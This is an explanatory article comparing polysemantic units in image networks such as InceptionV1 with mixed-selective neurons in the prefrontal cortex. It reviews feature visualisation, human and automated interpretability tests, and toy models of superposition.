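# Polysemantic units in vision networks and mixed-selective neurons in the cortex

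## What are polysemantic units and mixed-selective neurons?

A polysemantic unit is an element of an artificial neural network that responds to several seemingly unrelated features of its input. A mixed-selective neuron is a brain cell whose firing depends on two or more independent variables. The first term comes from research on the inner workings of artificial networks, the second from neurophysiology.

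A standard example of a polysemantic unit comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in this network, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The matching example from the brain comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to planning, making decisions and following rules. One neuron there, in a monkey that had to remember a sequence of two objects, fired when a particular object came first. Its response to that object was stronger in blocks of trials where the monkey would have to recognise the sequence later than in blocks where it would have to recall it. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes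 this dependence on the task in neurons of both the prefrontal and the parietal cortex.

Both findings go against an expectation that each unit or neuron has one function. In neuroscience, this expectation goes back to the "neuron doctrine". *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the doctrine led physiologists to look for each cell's one optimal stimulus and to sort cells into specialised classes. Researchers who study the internals of image networks have hoped for something similar, a network in which one unit represents a dog snout and another represents a left-facing curve.

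### Activations and firing rates

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer consists of channels, and each channel applies one small pattern of weights at every position of the layer below, which produces a map of where in the image that pattern occurs. A unit, in such a network, is one channel. At each position it multiplies the activations in a small patch of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero:

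activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are activations in the previous layer, and training sets the weights w and the bias b. An earlier unit excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. For instance, one car unit in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 combines wheels at the bottom of its patch with car windows at the top.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute a unit's activation exactly for any image, but a physiologist has to estimate a neuron's response from a sample of recordings. An electrode close to the cell picks up its spikes. Because the same stimulus evokes a different number of spikes each time, the experimenter repeats every condition, counts the spikes in a fixed period and averages them. The neuron's tuning is the set of average rates across conditions. It covers only the conditions in the experiment,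 so Vaccari and colleagues warn that some neurons that appear to have a single preference may be mixed neurons that haven't been tested under enough conditions.

### Activation space, directions and features

A layer with three units responds to an image with three numbers, which define a point in a space with three axes. Similarly, the activations of 500 units, or the firing rates of 500 neurons, define a point in a space with 500 axes. Such a space is called activation space. A direction in it is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A single unit corresponds to a direction with all its weight on one axis.

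A feature is a property of the input that the network or brain area represents, such as "car front" or "curve". Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, so the point moves further along a feature's direction the more strongly that feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect this, which is that the next layer computes weighted sums and can therefore pick up a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

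A stricter definition of "feature" is hard to find. Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out anything a network has learned that nobody understands yet. The third, their working definition, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and they admit that it is slightly circular. This makes polysemanticity hard to define too, because nobody can count the features a unit responds to without first deciding what a feature is.

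Features could lie along any direction in activation space, but Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect them to line up with single units. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so training may be more likely to align features with the units' axes. They call this a privileged basis. A cortical neuron also has its own threshold and its own nonlinear relation between input current and firing rate, so the argument plausibly applies to the brain too, though it doesn't guarantee alignment in either case.

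### Three kinds of selectivity

In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) define a mixed-selective neuron as one whose consistent activity depends on several statistically independent variables, and they classify these neurons by how the variables combine. In one of their examples, a mouse smells a fruit on another mouse's breath and later finds a fruit. The smell is the context C (0 for banana, 1 for strawberry) and the fruit it finds is the stimulus S (coded the same way), which gives four conditions. The table applies their formulas for three model neurons to these conditions, with firing rates as fractions of the maximum.

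| Smell (C) | Fruit found (S) | Pure: 1 − S | Linear mixed: 1 − (S + C)/2 | Nonlinear mixed: 1 − S·C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana (0) | banana (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| banana (0) | strawberry (1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| strawberry (1) | banana (0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| strawberry (1) | strawberry (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure neuron's rate doesn't depend on the smell. In the linear mixed neuron, each variable has a fixed effect: a strawberry lowers the rate by 0.5 whatever the smell was, and a strawberry smell lowers it by 0.5 whatever the fruit. The effects are not fixed in the nonlinear mixed neuron, where finding a strawberry makes no difference after a banana smell but silences the cell after a strawberry smell. If the effects are additive, the rates in the first and last rows have the same sum as the rates in the two middle rows. The sums are equal for the first two neurons (1 and 1) but not for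 the third (1 and 2).

Because real data are noisy, experimenters make this check with a regression that predicts the firing rate from the chosen variables. A neuron counts as purely selective if only one coefficient differs reliably from zero, and as linear mixed if several do. It counts as nonlinear mixed if adding products of the variables (here S·C) significantly improves the prediction of held-out data.

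Some papers use these terms differently. Vaccari and colleagues use "mixed selectivity" as shorthand for the nonlinear kind. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* introduces "non-linear mixed selectivity" as tuning to several parameters of task and behaviour, a definition that would also include the linear kind.

A simple circuit can produce either linear or nonlinear mixing. Suppose a neuron receives one input that signals the cue and another that signals the context. If only both inputs together can exceed its threshold, the neuron fires only for the combination, which is nonlinear mixing. If its firing rate instead rises in proportion to its input, the two effects add, which is linear mixing. A unit in an artificial network does the same arithmetic, a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, and Tye and colleagues remark that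 such units can hardly avoid mixed selectivity once their inputs carry different signals. We should therefore expect some mixing in both systems. It is harder to explain why particular things get mixed and whether the mixing is useful.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers often mention polysemanticity and superposition together, but polysemanticity is a property of a single unit and superposition is a property of a whole layer. A polysemantic unit responds to several features that appear unrelated, while a monosemantic unit responds to one. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions from which a later stage can still read each feature.

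The word entered the discussion of image networks through the car unit described above. In the next layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found no equally clean car unit. The network had spread the car feature over a number of units that seemed to respond mostly to dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer units, with little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Interference is the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with it. This error is rare when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of all possible features are present in any one input.

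In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so some units must take part in more than one feature, which makes them polysemantic. But units can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, before the ReLU, where activations can be negative, a cat face might change the activations of two units by (1, 1) and a car front by (1, −1). The first unit responds to both cats and cars, so it would look polysemantic if examined alone. Yet half the sum of the two activations gives exactly the amount of cat, and half the difference gives exactly the amount of car, even when both are in the picture. The two features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles to each other, although neither lines up with a single unit. Adding a third feature to the same two units would cause interference, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles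 to one another.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally and add that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. They say nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in any trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotation or accidents of training.

Rotation of this sort occurs in trained networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. For two tasks with no computation in common, they looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part of the network harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second. In networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), their index of dissociation was 0.00 when the parts had to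 be sets of whole units. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation of activation space, and to 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear transformation. The tasks therefore used separable parts of activation space that sorting the units into groups would not have revealed. The study separated whole tasks, each of which may involve many features, so it doesn't show whether features overlap within each part.

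### What gets mixed

In image networks, the mixed features are usually kinds of objects or parts of objects, such as cat faces and car fronts. In prefrontal recordings, they are usually task variables, such as which picture the animal saw, which rule applies, and which response it is preparing.

Most photographs contain neither a cat face nor a car front, and few contain both. But in a typical prefrontal experiment, every trial has a stimulus and a task, so every variable has a value. Shi and colleagues note the same difference between the theoretical models. Models of superposition assume that most features are absent at any moment, while the population-coding models they discuss give every variable a value on each trial.

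This difference makes it awkward to place unit 4e:55 in the table of selectivities. The two variables could be "cat face present" and "car front present". The unit responds to either alone, but testing whether it mixes them linearly or nonlinearly also requires its response to both together. Photographs rarely show both, although an experimenter could make such images by pasting. Another difference is that the two variables in a laboratory task are independent, because the experimenter combines them in every possible way. Cats and cars are not independent in a collection of photographs that mostly show one main object, since the presence of one makes the other less likely. People who call cats and cars unrelated mean that they can see nothing the two have in common.

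### When are two features unrelated?

That judgement can be wrong. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by a family of units in the early layers of InceptionV1, before working out that each responds to fine texture on one side of its patch and coarse, smooth texture on the other. This is a single feature, useful for finding the edge of an object against a blurred background, and the units had looked odd because nobody had thought of it beforehand. Another unit responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Olah and colleagues do not count it as polysemantic, because both triggers are dog heads. They rule out a hidden common factor for the cat-and-car unit by generating images that strongly excite it. These images contain whiskers, furry legs or shiny car fronts, and nothing in between.

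Recent work tries to rely less on researchers' visual judgement. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores the channels of an image network with an index calibrated against what chance would produce. The median score in the later of two layers was above the 75th percentile of the earlier layer. The paper attributes this to superposition, but an index of what single channels respond to cannot distinguish superposition from rotation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rate units in two families of current image models, DINOv2 and diffusion models. As model size increased, the monosemantic share grew among units with a counterpart in the other family and shrank among the rest. Replacing the human judge makes the ratings more uniform and allows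 far more of them, but it does not settle what "unrelated" should mean.

Physiologists have a similar problem, because whether a neuron counts as mixed can depend on how they define the variables. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to written praise and to spoken praise. It is a linear mixed neuron if the variables are "written praise" and "spoken praise", and a pure one if the variable is "amount of praise". Both descriptions are correct. Vaccari and colleagues suspect that such choices are biased, since a cell that encodes position is considered selective even though position consists of two coordinates, while a cell that encodes position and context is considered mixed because those two differ in meaning. Some properties of the whole population, such as the number of dimensions its activity occupies across a set of conditions, do not depend on how the experimenter names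 the variables.

So far, the likeness between unit 4e:55 and the prefrontal neuron is one of appearance, and it depends partly on the words used to describe them. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, calls the dispute over single neurons and the dispute over single units analogous, which could mean several things. The layer and the cortex might be doing the same thing, storing more features than they have elements. Their mixing might instead have the same cause, either a shortage of elements or just the fact that each one sums many inputs, but serve different functions. It might also serve the same function but have arisen in different ways. Or polysemantic units and mixed-selective neurons might only look alike.

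## How do we know that units in vision networks respond to unrelated things?

The evidence that unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars is two sets of pictures. The first contains photographs that strongly activate the unit, taken from ImageNet, the collection of about a million labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. The second contains images that a computer generated to activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published both sets in *Feature Visualization* (2017), more than two years before *Zoom In* made the unit well known. They listed its triggers as cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, whereas the list that Olah and colleagues gave in 2020 includes cat legs and omits foxes. The lists probably differ because both are people's descriptions of what they saw in the pictures.

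### Photographs and optimised images

Researchers find the photographs by running every image in a collection through the network, ranking the images by the unit's activation and looking at the top of the list. But a photograph contains many things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its strongest photographs would probably all show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responded to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the greenery in the background.

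Feature visualisation tries to avoid this problem by building an image from scratch. It begins with random noise. For each pixel, the computer calculates how much a small change would raise or lower the unit's activation (the gradient). It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the calculation on the new image:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

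Zimmermann and colleagues used a version of this method that takes at least 2,500 steps and ends with an image that activates the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Each step adds only what raises the activation, so a unit that responds to feathers should yield an image of feathers without a bird.

This simple procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly but that don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates them to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third is to search only among images that a separately trained generative model can produce.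 This gives the results that look most like photographs, but it is unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generative model. A readable feature visualisation therefore always depends partly on its makers' choices about what an image should look like.

### Finding more than one trigger

Optimisation usually arrives at a single kind of image, even if the unit responds to several. Researchers noticed this problem before anyone discussed polysemantic units. A unit that recognises dogs, for example, should respond to both a close-up of a dog's face and a whole dog in profile. Wei and colleagues sorted the activations for a category's training images into clusters and generated one image for each cluster. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), who called such units multifaceted, started the optimisation from different kinds of photographs instead of from noise, hoping each would lead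 to a different facet. According to *Feature Visualization*, this had limited success.

A unit can be multifaceted without being polysemantic. For example, a unit that responds to a dog's face and to its profile is responding to two views of a dog. Olah and colleagues later used "multifaceted" as the broader term for any unit that responds to several different cases, including both the dog-head unit and the cat-and-car unit.

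The 2017 article introduced a simpler way to obtain varied images. It generates several images at once and adds a diversity term to the objective, which rewards them for differing from one another. For each image, the computer first takes a layer's activations and calculates a table of numbers called a Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Aᵢ(p) · Aⱼ(p)

Here Aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p. The entry Gᵢⱼ is large if channels i and j are active in the same places, so the matrix records which textures and parts occur together but not where in the image they are. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images, a and b:

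D = − Σₐ Σ_b≠ₐ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The cosine is 1 if the two matrices are proportional, and it falls as they become less alike. Maximizing D therefore makes the images less similar, while the rest of the objective keeps each one activating the unit.

This can change the interpretation of a unit. For one unit in an earlier layer of InceptionV1, plain optimisation produced eyes and downward-curving edges, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had fur in common. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The diverse images for another unit showed several types of balls, and those for 4e:55 showed cats, foxes and cars.

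By pushing the images to differ, the diversity term is known to have a side effect: it can introduce things unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. A car in one of the diverse images therefore does not by itself show that the unit responds to cars. The photographs are needed because they also include cars, even though nothing forced them to differ from one another. The optimised images help with the weakness of photographs by showing the whiskers and the car fronts without the rest of the scene.

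### Could cats and cars have something in common?

Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit detects a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images contain details such as whiskers and furry legs. If the unit responded only to sleekness, for example, adding fur and whiskers would not raise its activation, so the optimisation would not have produced them. The legs also count against the idea that the unit responds to two round shapes side by side, like a cat's eyes or a car's headlights, because they contain no such pair.

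This is a good argument against any property that would make the details unnecessary, but a weaker one against a property that matters in addition to the details. For instance, the unit might respond to whiskers and to car grilles, but more strongly to either when two round shapes appear above it. Testing this would require pictures that vary the suspected property separately from the details, such as cars without headlights or pairs of discs on a plain background.

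Olah and colleagues ran tests of this kind on another family of units in InceptionV1, the curve detectors. They tested the units on artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. They also rotated photographs and saw that as one unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. Finally, they traced how the weights combine smaller pieces into a curve, then set weights by hand to build a curve detector that behaved much like the original. By contrast, the published evidence for the cat-and-car unit consists of pictures.

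Studying the weights could reveal whether the cat parts and the car parts excite the unit through different connections, but that wouldn't show that they are unrelated. The dog-head unit also receives left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, and nobody calls those unrelated. The experiments can establish that a unit has more than one trigger and that no obvious property explains them all, but whether the triggers are unrelated remains a judgement about their meaning.

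It is also easier to show that a unit has a second trigger than to show that it doesn't. A few clear photographs may be enough to show that it does. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even the full set of tests on the curve detectors could have missed a second stimulus that is rare or has a weaker effect.

### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Examples chosen for an article may not be typical of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units, so several studies between 2020 and 2024 tested large or random samples of units. Most used a task from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it very little, along with two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation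 range. The participant must choose the new photograph that strongly activates the unit. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as reference images and 82% of the time with optimised images. They were also slower and less confident with the optimised images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, 91% against 72%. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on units that looked especially clear than on randomly chosen ones. The number of reference images mattered more. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, their accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with an optimised image. Polysemantic units would contribute to this drop, since one image can show only one of the things they respond to, but so would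 ordinary variety within a single feature.

Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to 767 units in nine networks. They recruited participants online and kept 76,000 responses that passed their checks, with about 30 people judging each unit. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1 (which they call GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million. They also included ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Two other networks, one convolutional and one a transformer, had learned from 400 million captioned images with CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions.

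Participants scored about 80% on all nine networks when they had photographs for reference. Most of the differences between networks were not significant, even though larger networks have more units and might not need to share them between features. Scores were slightly lower for the ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for InceptionV1. A layer's depth made little difference in most of the networks, but depth and score were strongly correlated in the two CLIP networks. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

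These scores don't tell us how many units are polysemantic, because the task measures whether people can match new images to old ones, not whether the old ones have anything in common. Suppose that five of the nine strong reference images for 4e:55 show cats and four show cars. A participant who sees a car in one of the new photographs and a loaf of bread in the other will correctly choose the car, so the cat-and-car unit could get a perfect score. A unit with one feature that people don't recognise could get a low score. Borowski and colleagues looked at the units that participants found difficult. Some had very varied reference images, as one would expect of polysemantic units, but others had features that correspond to no human concept. For some units, the researchers could not work out how people had found the right answer.

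The same problem affects the automated version of the task, which *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) applied to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Instead of a participant, a program calculates how similar each new photograph is to the strong and to the weak reference images, using an existing similarity measure fitted to human judgements, and converts the comparison into a probability of choosing correctly. Its scores for the units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, and noise in the human scores would have limited even a perfect program to about 0.82.

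The program also predicted which 42 units people would find easiest and which 42 they would find hardest in each of two networks, and the results from 236 new participants matched its predictions. Across the whole collection, networks that classified images more accurately tended to have units with lower scores. This result covers more networks than the comparison of nine, but a low score could still mean either that a unit has many triggers or that it has one obscure trigger.

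### What the strongest images leave out

All of these methods concentrate on the images that activate a unit most. In the 2023 experiment, the reference photographs came from a unit's top 180, out of about a million, and the strongly activating test photographs came from the next 20. An image that produced 70% of the maximum activation could contain a different feature and never appear in the experiment. Borowski and colleagues also mention this criticism.

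To see how far people's understanding extended, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the networks with less extreme test photographs, taken from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. They left the reference images unchanged. In a collection of a million photographs, about ten thousand would activate the unit more strongly than these. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and it fell close to chance when they were optimised images. It dropped again at the 95th percentile. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found a similar decline with an automated version of the task, whether the program compared images by colour, visual structure or category.

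Images that activate a unit moderately might contain faint or imperfect versions of the feature in its strongest images. Olah and colleagues found this for curve detectors, which respond moderately to imperfect curves and to curves at slightly wrong angles. Or the moderately activating images might contain other features, in which case many units that look monosemantic from their strongest images are polysemantic at moderate activations.

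Zimmermann and colleagues favour the view that a unit behaves similarly across this range, because its activations form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, without a separate peak for the strongest images. But a unit with two triggers could produce the same shape if the two activate it over overlapping ranges. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to look at what the moderately activating images contain.

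Images can also look coherent for directions that have no special role in the network. *Feature Visualization* cites work by Szegedy and colleagues in which random combinations of units seemed just as meaningful as single units, and later work by Bau, Zhou and colleagues in which single units were meaningful more often. The experience it reports falls between the two, since random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than single units did. So if the images that activate a unit most strongly all show wheels, this is some evidence that the network uses the unit to detect wheels, but weaker evidence than it seems.

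A similar concern applies to sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions out of many. More recently, Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several measures of interpretability. A set of similar-looking images or a good description in words can therefore support a claim about a particular unit only after it has been compared with results from random directions.

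Optimised images can also mislead. Geirhos and colleagues (2023), cited by Zimmermann and colleagues, showed that such feature visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable. This seems to matter in practice, since optimised images were consistently less helpful than photographs in the experiments with people.

The photographs still support the main claim about the cat-and-car unit, that both cats and cars strongly activate it, because they don't depend on optimisation. But the list of triggers may be incomplete. The change from foxes in 2017 to cat legs in 2020 shows that a list depends on which images people examine and how they describe them, and images that activate the unit less strongly could add to it.

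### Newer networks

The cat-and-car unit belongs to a network from 2014, and the nine networks in the human experiments are also several generations old. Vision transformers have since become common, both on their own and as the image-processing part of vision-language models. They are harder to study with optimised images. Zimmermann and colleagues did not get coherent pictures when they applied the usual procedure to vision transformers. A published workaround produces intelligible pictures, but one of its steps adds so much noise that they considered the method close to a random search, and they tested the transformers only with photographs.

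Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, examined a larger CLIP transformer, ViT-L/14, with simple drawings instead. They made 500 images, each with one to five objects that varied in shape, colour and position (16 features in all). For each of 24,576 units, they took the 30 most strongly activating images and counted how often each feature occurred. If aᵢ is feature i's share of all the occurrences, the entropy of the unit is

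H = − Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

Entropy is low if a few features dominate and high if all of them occur about equally often. Among the units with the lowest entropy, one responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, and another to pink and black shapes. Maps of where in an image the first unit was active showed that it responded to images that contained its preferred features and was mostly inactive for an image that contained only a triangle.

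Controlled drawings have an advantage over photographs because the experimenter knows exactly which features each drawing contains. The top 30 of 500 images also make up 6% of the set, a much larger share than the top 200 photographs in a million (0.02%).

However, choosing the units with the lowest entropy favours units that are sensitive to more than one attribute, so their presence at the top of the ranking doesn't show how common they are. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so the top images for a unit that responds only to pink will include all sorts of shapes and positions. If each of those images contained one object, the unit's entropy would be about 3.1 bits, compared with 4.0 for a unit with no preference and about 2.4 for a unit that responds only to pink circles. Circles and squares may also be more closely related than cats and cars, since both are compact shapes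 and a unit might respond to something they share.

The responses of single units can't prove superposition, as Aravindan and colleagues believe they do, because a rotation of the features could produce the same mixtures. Aravindan and colleagues also suspect that the mixing makes vision-language models confuse which colour belongs to which object. They found that pairs of features that shared more units were closer together in the network's output and easier to confuse, though they describe this correlation as weak.

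*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the 2026 study in which a vision-language model rated the units, comes closer to a count. The monosemantic share rose with model size in one group of units and fell in the other, so an average over all units, like the one in the 2023 human experiments, could stay flat. However, the two studies used different networks and measures, so it is not clear that this is why the earlier one found no effect of size.

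## Does superposition explain these units?

According to the superposition explanation, the cat-and-car unit exists because the network has more features to represent than units, so features that rarely occur together share a unit. This explanation works well in small models whose features the researchers choose. It is harder to test in a network trained on photographs, because nobody has a list of its features and other processes can produce units that look the same.

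### A model with known features

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model that squeezes a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the list. The list f has n numbers, one for the strength of each feature, and the hidden layer h has only m activations, with m smaller than n. The model calculates

h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in activation space. Multiplying h by the transposed table Wᵀ measures how strongly h points along each feature's direction. The bias b shifts the results, and the ReLU sets negative ones to zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

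L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

added up over many inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a network that has to distinguish dog breeds, for example, floppy ears would be more important than most features.

Elhage and colleagues trained the model with five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. In each input, they set each feature to zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise to a random number between 0 and 1. When every feature was always present, the model represented the two most important features, each in its own dimension, and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions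 at any sparsity.

Representing more features lowers the loss, but interference between overlapping directions raises it. For an input that contains only feature i, at full strength, the false reading of another feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ), where Wⱼ·Wᵢ measures how much the two directions overlap. If the bias is zero or negative, a negative overlap adds no loss because the ReLU outputs zero. A sufficiently negative bias also removes the false reading from a small positive overlap, but it weakens correct readings too. Interference does more harm when an input contains several features, because it adds up and can distort the readings of features that are present. Such inputs become rarer as sparsity rises, so representing one more feature eventually lowers the loss more than the added interference raises it.

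In a model with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how often the features occurred from always to 1% of the time. The model either dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or made the two features share it, and the outcome changed abruptly as these settings varied. Shi and colleagues note that if both features are common and important, a version of this model without a bias may also give them nearly the same weight, so that it stores something like their sum and the two can't be distinguished.

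The hidden layer of the toy model has no activation function, so nothing makes its features tend to align with single units. The model can therefore explain when features share dimensions, but not which units represent them.

### Six features in four units

We can work out a similar case by hand. Let four units represent six features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). There are six ways to choose two units out of four, so each feature can have its own pair. Feature {1,2} adds 1 to the activations of units 1 and 2, feature {1,3} adds 1 to units 1 and 3, and so on. Each unit belongs to three pairs and therefore responds to three features. The readout for feature {i,j} is

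ReLU(hᵢ + hⱼ − 1)

which is the readout of the toy model with every bias set to −1. The table gives the six readings for three inputs.

| Features present | Units 1 to 4 | {1,2} | {1,3} | {1,4} | {2,3} | {2,4} | {3,4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2} and {1,3} | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

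When only one feature is present, the readout recovers it exactly. If that feature is {1,2}, units 1 and 2 sum to 2, and the bias of −1 leaves 1. The four pairs that share one unit with {1,2} each sum to 1, which the bias reduces to 0. The pair {3,4} sums to 0, so the bias takes it to −1, and the ReLU sets it to 0.

But if {1,2} and {3,4} are both present, all six features read as present. The features {1,3} and {2,4} would produce the same activations, so no other readout could determine which two features the input contained. If the two features present share a unit, they cause only two false readings instead of four, but both features read at double their true strength.

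Suppose that each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 73.5% of inputs (0.95⁶) contain no feature, and 23.2% (6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵) contain exactly one. The readout goes wrong on the remaining 3.3% or so, which contain two or more. A code that gives four features a unit each and drops the other two never confuses features, but it fails whenever a dropped feature is present, on about 9.8% of inputs (1 − 0.95²). The shared code therefore fails about a third as often as the separate code. Its advantage disappears once each feature occurs in about 22% of inputs. At 50%, the shared code fails on 89% of inputs and the separate code on 75%.

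Examined alone, unit 1 is a polysemantic unit much like 4e:55. It responds strongly to three triggers, and the one present can't be identified from its activation alone. It can be identified from the activations of both units in the pair.

### Features with opposite signs

Two features can even share a single dimension if they have opposite signs, so that h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. If both are present, they cancel and both appear absent. For features that are each present independently with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate an expected squared error of 2p² for the shared dimension, compared with p for a dimension that stores one feature and ignores the other. At p = 5%, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare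 the features are.

Cats and cars both excite 4e:55, so it isn't a case of one feature exciting a unit and another inhibiting it. That form of sharing also requires activations that can be negative. In a convolutional network, the ReLU would keep the positive activations from the first feature and set the negative ones from the second to zero. Such a unit would look monosemantic in a collection of the images that activate it most strongly.

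### How far can sharing go?

Fitting six features into four units saves only two units. *Toy Models of Superposition* cites a mathematical result that, in high-dimensional spaces, the number of directions almost at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For superposition to work, the readings must also stay correct when several features are present together.

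Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* how many features can be present at once for the same kind of readout. Each feature is either present or absent, and the readout only has to identify which are present. If features occur at random and rare failures are acceptable, up to about d/log n features at a time can be read out correctly from a layer of d units with well-spread directions for n features. If the readout must work for every combination of features, the limit is about √d. For 10,000 units and a million features, these formulas give roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

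*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses how much superposition can reduce the toy model's loss. It replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube, to make the model easier to analyse. Without overlapping directions, the model can reduce its loss by an amount proportional to p·d, where p is the probability that a feature is present. With overlapping directions and a cube, the best possible reduction is proportional to p·d³ when features are extremely rare and there are more than d³ of them. A linear model can't do better than p·d even if its directions overlap. The result supports the claim that superposition needs both rare features and a nonlinearity, but image networks don't use odd powers as their nonlinearity.

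The units of an image network have to compute new features from old ones, such as a car from wheels and windows, as well as store features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues trained a second toy model to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two ReLU units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When the features were sparse, the model learned to share units between features and still computed the absolute values.

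Later studies of a similar task, which Shi and colleagues review, had less consistent results. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

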